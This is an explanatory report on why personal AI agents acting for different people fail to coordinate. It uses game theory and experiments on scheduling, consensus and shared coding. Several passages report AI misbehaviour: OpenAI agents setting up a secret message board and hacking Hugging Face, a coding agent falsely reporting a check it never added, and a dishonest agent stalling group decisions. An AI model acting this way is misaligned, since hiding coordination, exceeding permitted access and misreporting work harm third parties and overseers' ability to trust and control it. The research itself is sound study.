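# Coordination failures among personal AI agents acting for different people

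## Personal agents, their users and the settings they share

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, its user, according to that person's preferences and instructions. It sends emails, books tables or makes offers itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers a question and leaves the next step to the user. An agent's actions usually involve something other people also use, such as a restaurant's booking system, a second-hand market or a road. A shared setting is any place, market, calendar, queue or computer system in which the agents of different users affect one another.

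When personal agents share a setting, things can go badly for everyone even if no agent malfunctions and each faithfully pursues what its own user wants. This is the central argument of the chapter on cooperation in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length report led by researchers at Google DeepMind. Making each agent more loyal or more capable does not obviously help, and can make matters worse.

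### What the products do in late 2026

The first personal agent to attract wide attention was OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025. Linux Journal's *OpenClaw in 2026* (2026) describes it as a layer that lets a language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini act on other software instead of only producing text. It is free and open-source, and users install it on their own machine. In February 2026 thezvi, in *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, relayed a list of what it could reach: the user's files, email and calendar, and a browser already logged in to the user's accounts. It keeps a memory between sessions, can message its user unprompted, and by default wakes every 30 minutes to run scheduled tasks. The project had over 145,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub that month, but a star takes one click and doesn't show that someone uses the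 software. HotNews.ro's *Ce este OpenClaw, numele care stârnește entuziasm și temeri* (2026), relaying CNBC, noted that the number of active users was unclear.

Meta introduced Muse, a consumer agent, on September 8, 2026. The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews* reports that it connects to Gmail, Apple and Google calendars, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable and, through a browser, other websites. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents, as Yildirim (2026) reported from Meta's call with analysts in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*. More than a quarter of Muse users shop with it, and their average purchase exceeds $200. These are Meta's own figures, and people who set up an agent may not rely on it. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape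 the digital economy* cites a similar outside count, from the data firm Sensor Tower, of more than 10 million downloads in little over a month. It adds that Muse retains users at about the same rate as ChatGPT.

OpenAI launched its own agents, Dots, on September 29. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026) describes a Dot as an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and access to more than 4,000 apps. Users can set rules for when it may act alone and when it must ask, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. A Dot with no task keeps researching in the background, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that it can then only read, not send messages or change anything. A smaller rival, the invitation-only Instinct, already checks its users in for flights, arranges dinners with their friends and looks for tickets to sold-out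 concerts. Because those tickets are limited, agents looking for them on behalf of different users compete with each other.

Developers have mostly built personal agents for one person. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when other people become involved, and found the same single-user assumption in the technical formats. Standard chat templates have a single role for human input, called "user". Training on human preferences commonly combines feedback into one score, which doesn't separately represent people who want different things. Chen and colleagues use "principal" for a user whose aims or authority an assistant should represent, and "non-user" for someone who never operates the assistant but is affected by its sensing, stored information or actions. An agent built this way may have detailed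 information about its user's preferences but almost none about the non-user on the other side of a transaction.

### Four road users at one crossing

Jansen (2026), in *From Human Negotiation to Agent Negotiation*, imagines a passenger in an automated ride-sharing vehicle that is nearing a crossing. A cyclist is coming from the side, a delivery robot is rolling along the pavement, and a pedestrian is about to step into the road. The vehicle brakes sooner than the passenger expected, apparently for the pedestrian. The cyclist speeds up and crosses first, and the robot stops because of its own internal policy. The passenger cannot tell whether the vehicle was following the passenger's preferences, reacting to the cyclist or using data from the road infrastructure. The passenger also has no practical way to ask for something different, such as bolder driving in light traffic but wide gaps around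 pedestrians.

Jansen proposes giving every road user a negotiating agent, which he calls a personal mobility agent. It would build a model of its user's preferences (acceptable safety gaps, comfortable acceleration, willingness to yield, tolerance for delay) from a few questions or a short calibration drive, then adjust the model as the user accepted or overrode its actions. At a crossing or a merge, the agents would propose manoeuvres to one another and agree on one within shared safety rules. A pedestrian's agent might ask for a larger gap, and a vehicle's agent might accept a slower merge because its passenger values a smooth ride. Users could read a summary of a line or so afterwards if they wanted to.

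Jansen's proposal is a position paper for a workshop at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction, and includes no prototype or experiment. Jansen acknowledges several difficulties. Many people in the street will have no agent, so the agents must still guess these people's intentions from their behaviour, as drivers do now. Users may also try to outsmart the system, and when several agents negotiate a manoeuvre, it is hard to establish who was responsible for it.

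Shared safety rules can forbid a collision, but they do not determine who goes first. If the passenger and the cyclist have both told their agents to be assertive, each agent serves its user by holding out for the other to yield, which game theorists call a game of chicken. Jansen's scheme gives the agents a way to negotiate but specifies little about what happens when their instructions are incompatible.

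### One owner, many owners, and disobedience

Much of the current work on "multi-agent systems" concerns teams of agents with one owner, rather than agents acting for different people. The start-up CellCog has 13 AI employees and one human, its founder Nitish Garg, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI expects that teams of Dots will eventually work for a single user. Agents on such a team can get in each other's way. But when two of Garg's agents clash, he can decide which one gives way, and both still serve the same interests.

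The same report also describes a gathering of agents that belonged to different people. In September 2026 the investor Dorothy Chang held a dinner in New York for 22 founders and investors, while 14 of their agents, one per person, met in an online chatroom. Chang said of the agents, "They are advocating on our behalf." Nobody at the dinner could have told all 14 what to do. The agents swapped offers and requests for help, and one guest remarked that they achieved nothing. The stakes were low, but the agents were acting for different users in a shared setting, which is the arrangement at issue here.

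The coordination failures in this report can occur even when every agent does exactly what its user wants, because the trouble comes from how the agents' actions combine. Disobedience is a separate subject. In July 2026, large groups of OpenAI's agents set up a secret message board and together hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That was a failure of control, but the agents coordinated rather well, messaging one another to hold or go so that they did not interfere with each other's work.

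### What changes when agents deal for people

People competed for restaurant tables, tickets and right of way long before they had software to do it for them. Using agents changes this competition in several ways, though the evidence so far is limited to a few anecdotes and reasoning from how the products work.

Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked Faff, an assistant service on WhatsApp, to book a courier. The delivery man soon begged him to stop the AI calls, which were coming every minute and keeping him from his work. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* reports that the errand ended with bookings on three platforms and a delayed refund. A person might have stopped after two calls and perhaps a second booking, because each attempt takes time and most people would feel they were being a nuisance after a third call. An agent can try again with almost no effort, and embarrassment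 won't stop it unless a developer has built in some substitute. The burden here fell on the courier, a non-user in Chen and colleagues' sense.

Personal agents are fast and persistent, and many can act at once. Dots work around the clock. If 10,000 people each want a cancelled booking at a popular restaurant, their 10,000 agents can keep checking for it all night, whereas the people themselves would have looked only once or twice.

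Agents also resemble one another more than their users do. All Dots run on the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenClaw's users choose from a short list of models. Two copies of one model asked to find a restaurant that is "somewhere nice and not too loud" are more likely to choose the same one than two strangers, who would search in different ways. This helps when users benefit from making the same choice and hurts when they need to make different ones.

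The other side also cannot see an agent's instructions. Jatin Sandilya, who runs an insurance brokerage in New York, told Mint that Muse helped sell his bed and mattress by talking to the buyer on Facebook Marketplace without involving him. A buyer can sometimes guess from a human seller's tone or hesitation how badly the seller wants the bed gone, but an agent's tone is a poor guide to the lowest price its user would take. The loss is greater at a crossing, where people rely heavily on eye contact and hand waves to coordinate.

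However, agents can exchange far more information in half a second than two drivers can with a nod, and Jansen's case for using agents rests largely on this. Delegation therefore removes some of the ways people coordinate and adds a new one. Which effect is larger has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may differ between a crossing and a market.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and a small dilemma

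Game theory gives a way to say precisely how loyal agents can leave their users worse off. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one user. Suppose that Ana and Ben each want dinner out on Friday and have not decided where. Each one's agent can hold a table at one restaurant, or hold tables at three and drop two of them at the last minute. When both agents hold one table, each user gets a payoff of 3. Holding three is worth 1 more to the agent's own user, who can choose late, and it costs the other user 2, because fewer tables remain. The numbers are illustrative, but they fix the whole table:

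| | Ben's agent holds one | Ben's agent holds three |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent holds one** | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 1, Ben 4 |
| **Ana's agent holds three** | Ana 4, Ben 1 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

Whatever Ben's agent does, Ana's agent does better for her by holding three tables than by holding one. Her payoff is 4 instead of 3 if Ben's agent holds one, and 2 instead of 1 if it holds three. The same is true for Ben's agent, so both agents hold three, and each user gets 2 when each could have had 3. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Holding one table each would be better for both users, but it is not an equilibrium, because either agent could then raise its user's payoff to 4 by holding three. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate than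 if none do.

The harm is harder to notice with more users. Suppose there are 100 users, and each agent that holds extra tables again gains 1 for its user and lowers the others' payoffs by a total of 2. Each of the other 99 users loses about 0.02, which nobody would complain about. But when all 100 agents do it, each user gains 1 and loses 2 (99 times 2/99), which brings the payoff back to 2.

Ana can tell her agent to be considerate, but if Ben does not do the same, she gets 1 and he gets 4. The users then face the same dilemma in choosing instructions that their agents faced in choosing how many tables to hold. The dilemma disappears if users care enough about one another. Suppose Ana counts each unit of Ben's payoff as *w* units of her own. Holding three tables then changes her total by 1 − 2*w*, which is a loss only when *w* is above one half. That seems plausible among friends. In the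 version with 100 users, she would have to care about strangers half as much as she cares about herself, and her agent would need a record of that concern, which an instruction to find a good table for Friday does not provide.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents can also fail together in ways that are not social dilemmas. The Cooperative AI Foundation report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures among agents into three types, according to the incentives behind them.

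Miscoordination happens when agents have the same aims but make choices that don't fit together. The simplest case is a coordination game, in which the parties gain by matching their choices and more than one match would work. For example, two friends want to see a film together and would be equally happy at seven or at nine, but one agent buys a ticket for seven and the other for nine. Conflict happens when the agents' aims differ, at least in part, and they reach an outcome that is worse for their users than another available one. Ana and Ben's dinner is an example of conflict. Collusion is cooperation where other people were relying on competition. If the agents of several people selling used beds all held out for a high price, they would serve their users very well, but buyers would pay more.

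The division matters because the remedies differ. Most people would first think of more communication, which solves the cinema problem if each friend's agent can see what the other is about to book. It doesn't help with Ana and Ben, because holding three tables is the better choice for each agent whatever the other does.

Real cases are often part coordination game and part conflict of interest. Jansen's passenger and cyclist both want to avoid a collision, but each would like to go first. The outcome alone may not show which part caused the failure. A rough test is to ask whether the users would have picked the same outcome if they had seen all the possible ones beforehand. If so, the failure was miscoordination, and if not, their interests conflicted.

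### What "no central authority" means

Laws and the people who run shared settings already constrain agents and their users. Traffic law binds the vehicle and the cyclist whether or not they have agents. Restaurants can ask for deposits. Platform owners can control access, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse from shopping on its site, citing concerns about how the agents handled customers' credentials and account data. Chang limited the agents in her chatroom to 30 minutes, banned links, and allowed them to share only what their humans had permitted.

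No person or company directs all the agents in a setting and can decide who gets what. Amazon can keep Muse out of its shop but does not control what Muse does at a restaurant. Chang could close the room, but she did not choose what the other guests' agents asked for.

The companies that make the agents come closest to such an authority. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants billions of Muses to work together in one network, though Yildirim notes that it is unclear what this would involve. If every buyer used Muse, Meta could in principle limit each agent to holding one table, which would resolve Ana and Ben's dilemma. But restaurants also take bookings from Dots, Instinct, copies of OpenClaw (whose code any user can change) and people who phone. If Meta limited only its own agents, its customers would be in Ana's position when her agent holds one table and Ben's holds three, and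 they could switch to a competitor's agent that holds three.

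## Why agents that talk to each other still fail to agree

Rita and Robert want to eat together tonight. She loves Japanese food, he prefers Italian, and the town has one sushi bar and one pizzeria. Each asks an AI assistant to arrange the dinner. In this example, from the Google DeepMind researchers' chapter on cooperation between assistants, the conflict is about as mild as one between two users can be, because they disagree only on where to eat.

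### Two restaurants and no plan

Suppose eating together is worth 2 to the user who gets their favourite food and 1 to the other, and that going to different restaurants is worth 0 to both.

| | Robert's agent books sushi | Robert's agent books pizza |
|---|---|---|
| **Rita's agent books sushi** | Rita 2, Robert 1 | Rita 0, Robert 0 |
| **Rita's agent books pizza** | Rita 0, Robert 0 | Rita 1, Robert 2 |

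Meeting at the sushi bar and meeting at the pizzeria are both Nash equilibria, since neither user gains by switching restaurants alone. The payoffs give the agents no reason to expect one over the other, and if each agent books its user's favourite, Rita and Robert each eat alone.

In another equilibrium, each agent chooses at random, with odds that make the other agent's two options equally good. Let *p* be the probability that Rita's agent books sushi. Robert's average payoff is then *p* × 1 if his agent books sushi and (1 − *p*) × 2 if it books pizza. These are equal when *p* = 2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 2/3. The same calculation for Rita's payoffs shows that Robert's agent books pizza with probability 2/3.

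They then meet over sushi with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and over pizza with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. In the other 5 cases out of 9 they miss each other, 4 times because each user goes to their own favourite restaurant and once because each goes to the other's. Rita's expected payoff is 2/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 = 2/3, and Robert's is the same. Either would be better off agreeing to the restaurant they like less, which is worth 1.

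Making the agents less partial to their own users would not help much. If each agent ignored its user's taste and tossed its own fair coin, the users would meet half the time and expect 3/4 each. If both agents could see a single coin and chose sushi on heads and pizza on tails, the users would always meet and expect 1.5 each.

### Matching without a word

People can often coordinate without the coin. If two strangers must name the same number between 1 and 100, only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers match, yet many people pick 1, 50 or 100 and succeed. The economist Thomas Schelling called such answers focal points, choices that stand out to everyone for reasons beyond the payoffs. If Rita and Robert ate sushi the last three times they met, the sushi bar is a focal point, provided both agents remember those meals.

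In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have focal points and whether these match people's. They put 28 multiple-choice questions to more than 20 models and compared the answers with those from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their score measures how often two randomly chosen respondents match. Random answers score about 1, and identical answers to a five-option question score 5. When the task was to match a partner, the models kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones.

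One question in the Nottingham study offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People trying to pick the same answer as each other overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. Another question lists four US states and a Canadian province. People chose Florida, while the models tended to pick whichever option came first, even though the researchers had shuffled the lists. This tendency would hurt personal agents in particular, because two agents searching for a restaurant will often see the results in a different order.

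More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote longer justifications and then often picked the first item anyway. A sentence or two of context helped, and the score on the Saturday-night question rose to 4.74 out of 5 when the prompt placed both players in Nottingham and asked what people there would like to do. Models from one family also matched each other better than a mixed group did, so two Muse users may find it somewhat easier to coordinate than a Muse user and an OpenClaw user.

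Different models can also confidently make opposite assumptions about what a signal means. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall that blocks Bob's view, which guarantees the pair a score of 5. The light helps only if the two have already agreed what it means, and they have not. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that "on" usually means cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought "on" naturally meant dog. On average, pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the wall.

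Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy, which made things worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%. In the rest, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Adding a short principle to both prompts that warned against arbitrary conventions got the agents to remove the wall consistently, but also made them too cautious in games where they could have built up a convention as they played.

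### Agreeing on a number

Rita's and Robert's agents can do more than flash a light. They can write to each other, and a single sentence ought to be enough. Once Rita's agent has announced a booking at the sushi bar, Robert's agent can give him 1 by following or 0 by going elsewhere. (An announcement like that can also be a way of putting pressure on the other side.)

Groups of agents can fail to agree even when no agent prefers one outcome over another. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on one of the starting numbers. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a reason, then voted on whether to stop. Of 600 runs with only cooperative agents, 41.6% ended in a valid agreement, with rates of 46.6% in groups of 4 and 33.3% in groups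 of 16. Most of the failed groups used all 50 rounds without agreeing, and few settled on an invalid number.

Several simple rules would solve the task. If every agent took the lowest number proposed, for example, the group would agree in one round. But the agents all have to use the same rule, because one that takes the lowest number may not match one that takes the most common. Choosing a rule is therefore a coordination problem of the same kind as choosing a restaurant.

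Agreement depended heavily on the model and on whether the prompt mentioned saboteurs. Qwen3-14B reached agreement in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Qwen3-14B's rate was 75.4% when the prompt didn't mention saboteurs and 59.1% when it warned that there might be some, although there were none. Both models are small by current standards, so these percentages are a poor guide to how Muse or Dots would do.

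### Booking a meeting with Professor Alvarez

Experiments at the University of Washington come much closer to what people use personal agents for. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents access to their users' calendars and had them arrange 30-minute meetings. In one scenario, students each want to see Professor Alvarez alone, and the professor's calendar also has time set aside for writing grants and revising papers. In the other, Alvarez wants a single staff meeting with all of a course's teaching assistants, who have few free slots in common.

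The researchers ran each scenario with 1, 3, 5 and 7 students or assistants, ten times per set-up. Every agent ran on GPT-5.4, except in some set-ups where one agent, usually the professor's, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. A run succeeded if all the agents agreed on the meeting times and kept every earlier commitment in their calendars. A single agent that could see all the calendars could have solved these problems. The agents had their goals and instructions for using the calendar and messaging tools, but no guidance on how to talk to one another.

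Chugh and colleagues also varied how the agents communicated. At first each agent kept a separate memory for each conversation, so the professor's agent could not see what one assistant had told it while writing to another. Then they gave each agent one memory across all its conversations. For the staff meeting, they also tried a group chat that delivered every message to everyone in the same order. The table gives the staff meeting results.

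| Set-up | Models | Success, 3 assistants | Success, 5 assistants | Messages per run, 5 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memories | All GPT-5.4 | 50% | 30% | 242 |
| Separate memories | One Claude | 0% | 0% | 126 |
| Shared memory | All GPT-5.4 | 70% | 50% | 237 |
| Shared memory | One Claude | 100% | 90% | 204 |
| Group chat | All GPT-5.4 | 90% | 60% | 10 |
| Group chat | One Claude | 90% | 80% | 46 |

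Ten runs is a small sample, and the difference between 80% and 90% is a single run. But shared memory raised the number of successes in groups with Claude from zero to nine in ten, both with five assistants and with seven, and chance is unlikely to explain that.

The individual meetings went better when there were few students. With separate memories and GPT-5.4 for every agent, the agents found a place for every student in all ten runs with one student and all ten with three, but in only six of ten with five. The groups with Claude did so in nine, seven and six runs, respectively.

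These failures happened mostly because the professor's agent gave out slots in the order students asked and turned later students away without checking whether an earlier booking could move. Suppose Alvarez is free on Tuesday and Thursday. Dana can come on either day and gets Tuesday. Eli can only come on Tuesday and is turned away, although moving Dana to Thursday would have worked for everyone. Shared memory did not fix this, and in some runs that used it, a student's agent interfered with an earlier commitment, for instance by mistaking an existing meeting with an adviser for the one with Alvarez.

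Agents also had trouble ending conversations. A student and a professor need only a few messages to fix a meeting time, but two GPT-5.4 agents with separate memories averaged 162 messages. After booking the slot, they kept exchanging pleasantries and acknowledgements, and they often shared their own reasoning, which gave the other agent something new to answer. The average was 19 when one of the agents was Claude. The loops wasted time and money, but all ten GPT-5.4 runs still succeeded in booking the meeting.

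The zeros in the table have a different cause. Claude, as the professor's agent, tended to begin by asking all the assistants when they were free. This was sensible, but with separate memories it could not combine the replies. Some groups kept talking without settling on a time, and in others the assistants recorded different times for the same meeting. GPT-5.4 was more likely to propose a time immediately. If the time suited everyone, the assistants recorded it and the meeting was settled. If it didn't, the agents often failed to find another. This cruder approach succeeded in half its runs with three assistants, while Claude's never succeeded until the researchers gave it a memory that suited its approach.

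Group chat greatly reduced the number of messages, but it let replies cross, because other messages can arrive while an agent is still writing its own. Chugh and colleagues give an example with three agents. Alice proposes Tuesday. Bob accepts, but Cara asks for Wednesday, so Bob agrees to Wednesday instead. Alice concludes that everyone prefers Wednesday and announces it, just as a message arrives from Cara accepting Tuesday. This is the polite miss from the restaurant game, and it happened because each agent was trying to accommodate the others.

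Agents can resolve such a clash by retrying with a little randomness. If Rita's and Robert's agents repeated their weighted draw after every clash, the chance that they would still disagree after five rounds is (5/9)⁵, or about 5%. But this works only if both agents notice the clash and neither has done anything irreversible, such as paying a deposit. Chugh and colleagues would rather prevent the crossing, and their proposed five-layer design includes rules on who may speak next.

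When the researchers replaced one of these honest agents with a dishonest one, it could often stall the group by answering promptly and always having an excuse, because nobody had specified how many people were enough to go ahead. Agents also rearranged their users' calendars because of false claims, sometimes after noting that they had not verified them. Berdoz and colleagues saw something similar when they added one saboteur to eight cooperative agents. Agreement became much rarer, mainly because the group never settled on a decision.

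### Coding agents that break their word

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in programming, where tests can show whether two pieces of work fit together. Two agents each added a feature to separate copies of the same software project and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the results and tested both features. Across 652 tasks, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

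The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps messaging each other, which reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents could agree on who would change which lines and still build parts that didn't fit together, because they had never discussed what the code should do.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had been told its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's work would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. The other 26% were communication failures, such as a direct question left unanswered.

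CooperBench's agents, however, were teammates. The researchers had made sure that the features were compatible, and neither agent had a private calendar to protect or a user with preferences of their own. A manager could have avoided the problem by giving both features to one agent, but nobody can do that for Rita and Robert without access to both of their private lives. A personal agent's promises are often easier to check, though. An agent that says it has booked a table can forward the confirmation, whereas CooperBench's agents could not see each other's copies of the code.

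*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) moved the coding test closer to the situation of personal agents. Two agents each take a request from a different developer, and by default neither knows that the other exists. In the hardest tasks, the obvious ways of meeting the two requests conflict, but a solution that satisfies both exists. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent with both requests solved 62% of these tasks, while two agents working in parallel solved 16%. Adding a messaging channel raised this to between 20% and 32%, depending on its design, whereas simply having one agent work after the other had finished raised it to 54%.

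The agents' messages were mostly sensible. In these tasks, 88% of the conversations dealt with the code in dispute, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and then failed because each agent left the merging to the other.

### What better models would fix

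Some of these failures have probably become less common, because the products already use newer models than the experiments did. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, while Chugh and colleagues used GPT-5.4. Endless acknowledgements look like the easiest failure to remove, since replacing one of two GPT-5.4 agents with Claude cut the average number of messages from 162 to 19. A more careful model would also confuse one calendar entry with another less often. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test in which agents plan physical tasks together, the average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively steady.

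The content of messages may be improving too. Khatua and colleagues reported vague and inaccurate messages from models released in 2025, while Mediratta and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 mostly discussed the right thing. The studies used different tasks, so this comparison is rough. Timing remains a problem. In Khatua and colleagues' study, the software showed each message to the recipient at its next step, but agents sent some messages too late to affect a decision. In Mediratta and colleagues' study, agents had to check for messages themselves and did so mainly at the start and end of a turn. Automatic delivery could shorten that delay.

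Better planning should also fix the problems caused by first-come booking, since the professor's agent hears from every student and could work out that Dana should move. The agent would still need Dana's agreement, and Claude Opus 4.8 did not reliably get that far.

Keeping a separate memory for each conversation is a software design choice. No model, however capable, can combine replies that it never sees together. Developers can merge the memories, but this reduces privacy. When Claude, as the professor's agent, had one memory for all its conversations, it frequently sent students updates about meetings that had nothing to do with them.

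Better models alone seem least likely to prevent failures caused by crossed replies and clashing conventions. An agent cannot take account of a message that hasn't arrived. A rule for breaking ties works only if both agents think of the same one, and the evidence that more capable models do so is mixed. In the cat-and-dog game, the small Qwen3-14B played safe where GPT-5.2 often gambled on the light. Among newer models, Hayler and colleagues found that more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to play safe, yet GPT-5.6 Sol played safe far less often than GPT-5.2.

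*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of prompted agents failed to agree even when saboteurs made up less than a third of the group, a level at which classical algorithms guarantee agreement. Putting a fixed procedure of that kind around the same agents restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other.

For two people choosing a restaurant, the rule can be simple and need not be fair. Suppose both agents let the user whose name comes first in the alphabet choose. Rita and Robert will then eat sushi every time. Robert gets 1 to Rita's 2, but that is still more than the 2/3 he could expect when the agents were choosing at random.

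## Who yields when two agents want the same space

Unlike Rita's and Robert's agents, which had to make the same choice, two cars that reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends have to make different ones, because one should go while the other waits. Each passenger would rather go first, and the worst outcome comes when neither car waits. This is a game of chicken, like the one between Jansen's passenger and cyclist.

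### Pressing one time in nine

Maya and Leo are each riding in an automated car, and the bridge between them is one lane wide. Each car's agent can press (drive on) or yield (slow down for the other car). If both yield, they lose a little time sorting out who goes first.

| | Leo's agent yields | Leo's agent presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya's agent yields** | Maya 1, Leo 1 | Maya 0, Leo 2 |
| **Maya's agent presses** | Maya 2, Leo 0 | Maya −8, Leo −8 |

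The game has two simple Nash equilibria, one in which Maya goes first and one in which Leo does. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its user's payoff from 1 to 2 by pressing. Nothing in the table favours Maya over Leo, so the agents may choose at random, as in the restaurant game.

Let *q* be the probability that Leo's agent presses. Maya's expected payoff is 1 − *q* if her agent yields, and 2(1 − *q*) − 8*q* = 2 − 10*q* if it presses. These are equal when *q* = 1/9. In this equilibrium, each agent presses 1 time in 9, both press 1 time in 81, and each user's expected payoff is 8/9.

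If each user loses *C* in a collision instead of 8, the same calculation gives a pressing probability of 1/(1 + *C*) and an expected payoff of *C*/(1 + *C*). Agents therefore press more often when a clash is less harmful. Suppose safety software always stops both cars in time, so that each user loses only 1 in a clash, for the minutes spent in a standoff on the bridge. Each agent now presses half the time, and one meeting in four ends in a standoff. The expected payoff falls from 8/9 to 1/2, so the users are worse off by their own reckoning even though no cars collide.

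### A signal both agents can see

A traffic light at the bridge would do better. It would show green to one car and red to the other, and each car would get green half the time. Each user would get 2 on green and 0 on red, an average of 1, and the cars would never collide.

Neither agent gains by ignoring the light if the other obeys it. On red, the other car is coming, so pressing would turn a payoff of 0 into −8. On green, the other car is waiting, so yielding would turn 2 into 1. The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Each party receives an instruction drawn at random by a rule they all know, and no party gains by disobeying its instruction while the others obey theirs. The coin that Rita's and Robert's agents could both see was another example.

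The users would also average 1 if both agents always yielded, but that arrangement would break down as soon as one agent pressed. If each agent sees only its own instruction, both can yield most of the time and still have no reason to disobey. For example, a device could draw one of ten cards. On one card, Maya's agent is told to press and Leo's to yield, on another the roles are reversed, and on the other eight both are told to yield. When Maya's agent is told to yield, nine cards are possible, and Leo's agent presses on one of them. That 1 in 9 chance is just high enough that pressing brings no gain. Each user still averages 1, but in eight meetings out of ten neither gets 0.

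At a bridge without a traffic light, two agents need another way to decide who crosses first. A habit such as giving way to the right works if both agents know it. A reservation system that hands out time slots would also work. Or the agents could exchange messages to make a shared random draw, provided both stick to the result.

### Setting an agent never to yield

Suppose users can choose how assertive their agents are, and other agents can read the setting. Maya chooses "never yield", while Leo leaves his agent flexible. Leo's agent can get him 0 by yielding or −8 by pressing, so it yields, and Maya gets 2. Leo gets less than Maya because his agent was able to adapt, even though it chose the best option available to him.

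Maya has committed herself by giving up her freedom to choose later, in a way that others can see and believe. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why this can be an advantage. Suppose a buyer would pay $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. If he makes a binding bet with a third party that loses him $5,000 if he pays more, the claim becomes true, and the seller can only take $16,000 or leave it. On the road, a driver can speed up until he cannot stop, and another driver who realises this has to yield. Schelling also noted that people can commit themselves by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side.

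The "never yield" setting has to be hard to undo. If Maya can cancel it with a tap from the back seat, Leo's agent might refuse to yield too, expecting her to back down.

A traffic light can also fail when an agent visibly commits to ignoring it. An agent that runs a red light without warning collides with a car that trusted its green. But if Leo's agent knows beforehand that Maya's ignores lights, it will wait even on green. Maya's agent can then run red lights safely, and has no reason to obey them unless the police or someone else penalizes it.

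Leo can also choose "never yield", and if both users do, their cars collide, so choosing a setting is another game of chicken. Suppose many users choose before they know whom they will meet, and a share *s* of them choose "never yield". Two flexible agents without a light get 8/9 each, so a flexible agent expects (1 − *s*) × 8/9, while a never-yield agent expects 2 − 10*s*. The two settings do equally well when *s* is 5/41, or about 12%. At that share, the extra option roughly doubles collisions, from one meeting in 81 to one in 41, and lowers each user's expected payoff from about 0.89 to 0.78.

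Each user wants to commit before the others do. *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 online essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how agents that care only about consequences can rush to commit before they know enough to do it sensibly. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently, and their commitments lock them into a war when they meet. A milder version could happen on the bridge. One user tells an agent never to yield to a car that arrived later, and another tells an agent never to yield to a car going downhill. Both rules sound reasonable, but if the first user's car arrives first and is going downhill, neither agent will yield.

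Being first in such a race depends less on when each side commits than on which side has learned of the other's commitment. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, with each offer becoming binding when it is signed. If their letters cross, both are bound to incompatible offers and there is no sale. Someone known to be out of reach has the advantage, because news of the other side's commitment cannot deter that person. An agent could get the same advantage by being known not to read other agents' settings, which is bad behavior to reward in a shared environment.

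Kokotajlo was thinking of systems far more powerful than a car's driving agent, and was not certain that the problem is a big one. But one reason for concern also applies to ordinary software. A developer can bind an agent to a commitment by changing its code, which is easier than it is for people to bind themselves for life.

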